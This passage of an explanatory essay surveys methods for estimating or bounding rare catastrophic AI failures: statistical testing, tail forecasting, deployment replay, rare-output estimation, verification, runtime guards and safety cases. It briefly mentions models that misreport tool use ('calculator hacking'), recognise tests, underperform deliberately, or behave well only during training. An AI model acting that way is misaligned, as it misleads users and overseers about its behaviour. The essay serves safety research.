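At the higher rate, about 46 queries have a 95% chance of producing at least one severe error. At the lower rate, reaching that chance takes about 1,000. If a developer claimed that a model makes such an error less than once in a million queries, a single one in those 1,000 queries would be enough to reject the claim, because a model that met the claim would have at most a 0.1% chance of making any. But 1,000 answers without a severe error would support only the claim that the rate is below 0.3%.

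When errors are this common, a few thousand queries are also enough to tell a good model from a much worse one.

Testers can measure much lower failure rates when the task is narrow and the correct answer is known. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives models simple mathematics problems built from templates, changing the names and numbers each time. One small model's error rate ranged from about 2 to 40 in 10,000, depending on the template and test settings. Some combinations of model and template produced no errors, which put an upper bound of about 5 in a million on their error rates. Changing the names made little difference, but errors were concentrated at a few values of some numbers. A tester who left those values out would have greatly overestimated the model's reliability.

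### Are rare catastrophes the wrong concern?

One could object that ordinary testing and monitoring are enough because most harm from AI is frequent and modest. Pan and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained invented references and a made-up court quotation. A few thousand realistic tests can reveal such errors if they are common, and a company can correct them after they happen.

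Bloomfield and Rushby partly support this view. They expect significant, widespread hazards as people build AI into other systems, and think much of the discussion focuses on existential threats instead. In their 2025 paper, they add that minor risks can become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. If one request in 10,000 caused harm, ChatGPT's traffic would produce 250,000 harmful cases a day. But about 30,000 tests with no harmful result would be enough to support the claim that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000.

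The objection is a good reason to do this testing, but it doesn't show that rare catastrophes matter less. Suppose each of those 250,000 cases did $100 of damage, or $25 million a day in total. A $1 trillion catastrophe once every 110 years, or once per 10¹⁴ requests, would do as much damage on average. Frequent harms are the larger problem only if such catastrophes are rarer than that, and testing could show this only after 330 years of ChatGPT's traffic without one.

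## Can rare AI failures be predicted or ruled out without being observed?

If a catastrophe is too rare to appear in any feasible test, evidence about it must come from elsewhere. Researchers have tried to forecast it from near misses, calculate its probability from a model's internal workings, prove that it can't happen, and surround the model with simpler systems that would stop it. Each approach relies on an assumption in place of the missing observations. In most cases, the doubtful assumption is that someone has correctly described the conditions the model will face.

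### Measuring near misses

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request may still answer it on another try. The chance of this varies greatly between refusals, but the refusals themselves look alike. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

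Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to make forecasts. They measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Each elicitation probability p becomes a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The statistics of extreme values suggest that, among the highest scores, the fraction S of requests scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

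ln S = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of requests. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that one test request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for one request in 10,000 and about 1.7% for one in 100,000. A developer who has seen only refusals would learn that some users will probably find a request that works.

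In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

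These figures are for the probability of one particular harmful sentence. That probability takes little compute to calculate, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test requests to the 2.5 billion prompts that ChatGPT handled each day in 2025 would cover more than six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but they could not check this because that would have taken billions of requests.

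### Requests that the test set lacks

A trend in test results can be extrapolated to rarer failures only if the test set contains the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) consider a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while ten billion prompts in real use would contain about a hundred. If the model treats these prompts differently from all the others, its scores on the others are no evidence of how it will respond to these.

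This problem also arises with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

One proposal is to change the model instead of the forecast. During extra training, the method repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecasts the worst scores in the second from the first, and adjusts the model to shrink the error. It allows only adjustments that lower a risk score, to keep the model from becoming predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, and the worst-case risk fell too. The method is promising for known kinds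 of failure, but the training inputs must include the rare kind of request that causes the failure, so someone must already have found it.

Small changes in wording can also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³, a factor of 300 million.

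Such probabilities are too small to measure by asking 10,000 times. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which makes rare events more common and then corrects for the change. They alter the model's internal activity to make it more likely to comply, collect its answers, and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, and they generally need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct measurement. The method requires access to the model's internals and an AI judge that recognises harmful answers. They checked it against 10,000 direct samples per request, so the factor of 300 million depends on an estimated probability far below any they could confirm.

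### Replaying real conversations

A developer can test a new model on past user conversations instead of guessing what users will ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT's models. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used an AI grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared these predicted rates with the actual ones.

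The predictions were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. Overall, the predictions were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but they beat that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

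Replay also helps with models that recognise tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at most about 14% of replayed ones. Even if a model always behaves well in tests that it recognises, recognising 14% of them weakens the zero-failure bound by a factor of only 1.2.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools respond to the agent's actions. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools, using the original session and a copy of the code. An AI judge that compared real and simulated coding sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

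Outsiders can use the public WildChat dataset in place of private conversations, but the average error rises from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. OpenAI reports in a blog post on this work that the predictions get worse where current use has diverged most from WildChat, especially for technical tasks and agents.

None of these methods reliably detects the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%. Misbehaviour at that rate would occur 75,000 times a day in ChatGPT's 2025 traffic. They also point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

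### Probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether they could estimate from a model's internal workings how often it will do something nobody has seen it do. To check their estimates, they needed models small enough to measure the true probabilities directly, so they ran three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, on 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight types. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its first choice for the next one, which had a true probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect even one example from random inputs.

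Two of their methods use importance sampling. They calculate which changes to the input would make the target token more likely, search in that direction, and correct the estimate for the search. Two others, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, estimate the probability without looking for an input that causes the event. The better of these records the list of numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token and splits each list into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every other run, so 65,536 real runs give 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial runs that would produce the target token. This works if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent.

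Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find an input that causes the rare output. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to scramble its input irreversibly, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate. A search would also fail against a model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret code. Wu and Hilton hope methods that don't rely on search could eventually expose a model that behaves well only during training. Testers would define a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might meet in use, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic action across that range.

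The ranking of the methods is less secure than it appears because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that, without this adjustment, importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest events, while the activation method gave estimates that were too high.

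The same study introduces a method that reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If one internal state in ten comes fairly close to producing the target, one in ten of those comes closer, and so on for eight steps, the target's probability is 10⁻⁸. No step requires finding anything rarer than one in ten. This method was less biased than the older activation method, but its errors varied more from token to token. When underestimates are much worse than overestimates, as they are for catastrophes, the older method can be the better choice.

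*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the stepwise idea to much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. The researchers estimated the probability of extremely long answers, which waste computing power, using as few as 200 test prompts per estimate. But the prompts are strings of tokens built from random numbers, and the results vary with the method used to build them. Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities are for comparing models under fixed conditions and don't estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

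Sampling may not even be necessary. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a calculation that is more efficient than sampling for simple, wide, untrained networks. Training adds structure that such a calculation can't assume in advance. Wu and Hilton also acknowledge that the failures that matter most are long sequences of actions, such as forming and carrying out a plan, rather than single tokens.

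### What a proof about a network covers

A proof would make it unnecessary to estimate a probability at all. Suppose a tiny neural network converts two sensor readings x and y, each between −1 and 1, into an elevator angle in degrees:

max(0, x + y) + max(0, x − y).

Engineers want to prove that the angle never exceeds 3 degrees. The angle is the sum of two terms, neither of which can be larger than 2, so a quick calculation gives a limit of 4, which is too high to prove this. A verifier can instead check each combination of positive and zero terms separately. If both terms are positive, their sum is 2x, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, the sum is also at most 2, and if neither is, the sum is zero. So the angle never exceeds 2 degrees for any readings in the range.

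Each such on-or-off unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units allow up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Verification programs use quickly computed limits to rule out most cases at once, but those limits tend to loosen with each layer of the network. Large language models have billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

Verification is difficult partly because of size and partly because it requires a precise statement to prove. A verifier can check a numerical statement such as "the angle stays below 3 degrees". But nobody knows how to express "the model never helps anyone build a weapon" in terms of a network's outputs, because it depends on what people could do with a text. AI agents that write machine-checked proofs can reduce the labour of verification, but they still need a precise statement to prove.

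### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes including the missing statement about the world in the proof. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states the property the system must satisfy. A verifier provides assurance that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. For the elevator program, the world model would include the physics of flight, and the specification might forbid a stall.

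The main objection is that the proof can't rule out errors in the world model or the specification, so the risk moves there. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same concern about ordinary software in 1993. Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI "speculative" because avoiding faults this way requires a thorough understanding of the system, its context and its requirements, which they consider currently infeasible for AI. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to rely on, since errors in its observations, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model is updated.

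Guaranteeing a very low failure rate requires a very accurate world model. Suppose that the model's probabilities are wrong by at most ε in each cycle of the elevator program. Over the 36,000 cycles in an hour, the calculated chance of a crash can then be wrong by up to 36,000ε. To guarantee a crash rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, ε must be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. If engineers tried to establish that by watching for events that the model rules out, they would need to see none in about 10¹⁴ cycles. That would take 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 342,000 years, which is as long as testing the program directly.

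Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial answer. The world model can be incomplete or inexact as long as it is detailed enough for the specification in question, and it should be conservative where feasible. If it allows for gusts stronger than any that occur in nature, engineers don't need to know how often each gust occurs. However, if the model is very conservative, the verifier may be unable to prove any action safe. Engineers still have to believe that the model includes every relevant danger. That belief resembles a probability of perfection, and they would have to justify it in the same way.

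Another reply is to let the AI system improve its world model as it works. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that engineers can also analyse formally, so that the system can detect and correct departures from its specification during use. It cites research in which the error from a learned model's simplifications can be measured. But those measurements come from situations the system has already encountered, and a new situation could cause a catastrophe before the system can learn from it.

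The proposal therefore looks strongest for systems whose dangers follow well-understood physics. It is much weaker for a chatbot, whose dangers depend on what its users believe and do.

### Simple guards around a complex model

Bloomfield and Rushby assume the opposite, that nobody will soon understand AI models well enough to vouch for them. They suggest trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems, some of which engineers can assure by conventional means. These guards check the model's behaviour while it runs and step in if it becomes dangerous. Where one guard isn't enough, others can serve as backups.

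Using a separate guard to check an AI's output suits tasks whose results are easy to check. When an AI agent writes a proof, the proof assistant's kernel is the guard, and the agent can be wrong thousands of times without doing harm. If a guard is simple enough that it may be perfect, an assessor can also use Littlewood and Rushby's result that the probability of both failing is at most the agent's failure probability times the probability that the guard is imperfect.

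Many guards can't be that simple, as Bloomfield and Rushby admit. A guard for a self-driving car can calculate a safe braking distance with a few lines of provably correct arithmetic, but it first has to detect the truck ahead, which takes machine learning. Suppose the car's vision system misses a stopped truck once in 100,000 encounters. If the guard relies on the same vision system, it can't reduce crashes into stopped trucks below 10⁻⁵ per encounter, however good its arithmetic.

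Giving the guard its own sensor and software helps, though perhaps not by much. If the guard misses trucks as often as the first system does, the chance that both miss the same truck would be 10⁻¹⁰ if their errors were independent. It would be about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ if their errors had a correlation of 0.26, the figure measured for language models from different families. Guards for language models have the same problem, because a guard must understand a text to decide whether it is dangerous.

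Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several ways to reduce the trust needed in perception. One is to divide a system's operating conditions into very narrow sets, so that each perception component has a simpler task. Another is to use a hierarchy in which a guard that depends on machine learning is itself guarded by a simpler one. They accept that most systems will also need some direct assurance of the AI. Their approach is still the most practical of those considered here, because it can reduce harm even when nobody knows how often the model fails.

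### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A developer who wants to rely on several of these methods has to explain how they fit together. Safety engineers do this with a safety case, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure as claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. The claim might be that a model can't carry out a certain cyberattack, and the evidence might be that it failed a set of hacking tests. The argument has to explain why failing those tests means the model would also fail in a real attack.

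Lee and colleagues give several reasons why the traditional approach fits AI badly. Engineers specify what an aircraft system will do before they build it, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. Often there is no agreed correct answer to test against, so developers argue that the model is no worse than whatever it replaces. When a company builds a product on another company's model, that model may change without notice. Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates that link a safety case to continuing tests, so that the case changes with the system.

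Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) mainly for neglecting decisions made during development. They also point to a published template that uses test evidence as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. One critic thinks developers should gather evidence about risks instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that, in established practice, the purpose of a safety case is to gather that evidence throughout development.

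A decision-maker also needs to know how likely the main claim is to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a framework called Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks. The assessor first checks that the argument is logically sound and complete, then states how strongly they believe its conclusion as a probability. This can show which doubts matter most and when the developer has done enough work.

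Confidence in a claim falls quickly when the claim has several parts. Suppose the cyberattack argument depends on four statements: the developer has considered every important kind of attack, the tests are no harder than real attacks, the testers brought out the model's full abilities, and the model didn't deliberately underperform. If an assessor is 95% confident in each, the doubts can add up to 20%, leaving 80% confidence in the conclusion. To be 99% confident in the conclusion, the assessor would need to be about 99.75% confident in each statement.

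Even 99% confidence in a safety argument would be far too low for an existential risk if we had to assume that disaster was certain whenever the argument was wrong. To meet Russell's suggested limit of one in 100 million (10⁻⁸), our total doubt about the argument could then be no higher than that limit. A guard eases this requirement because it can limit the harm when the argument is wrong. But if the guard lets a catastrophe through one time in 1,000 in those cases, 1% doubt still leaves a worst-case risk of 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the limit.
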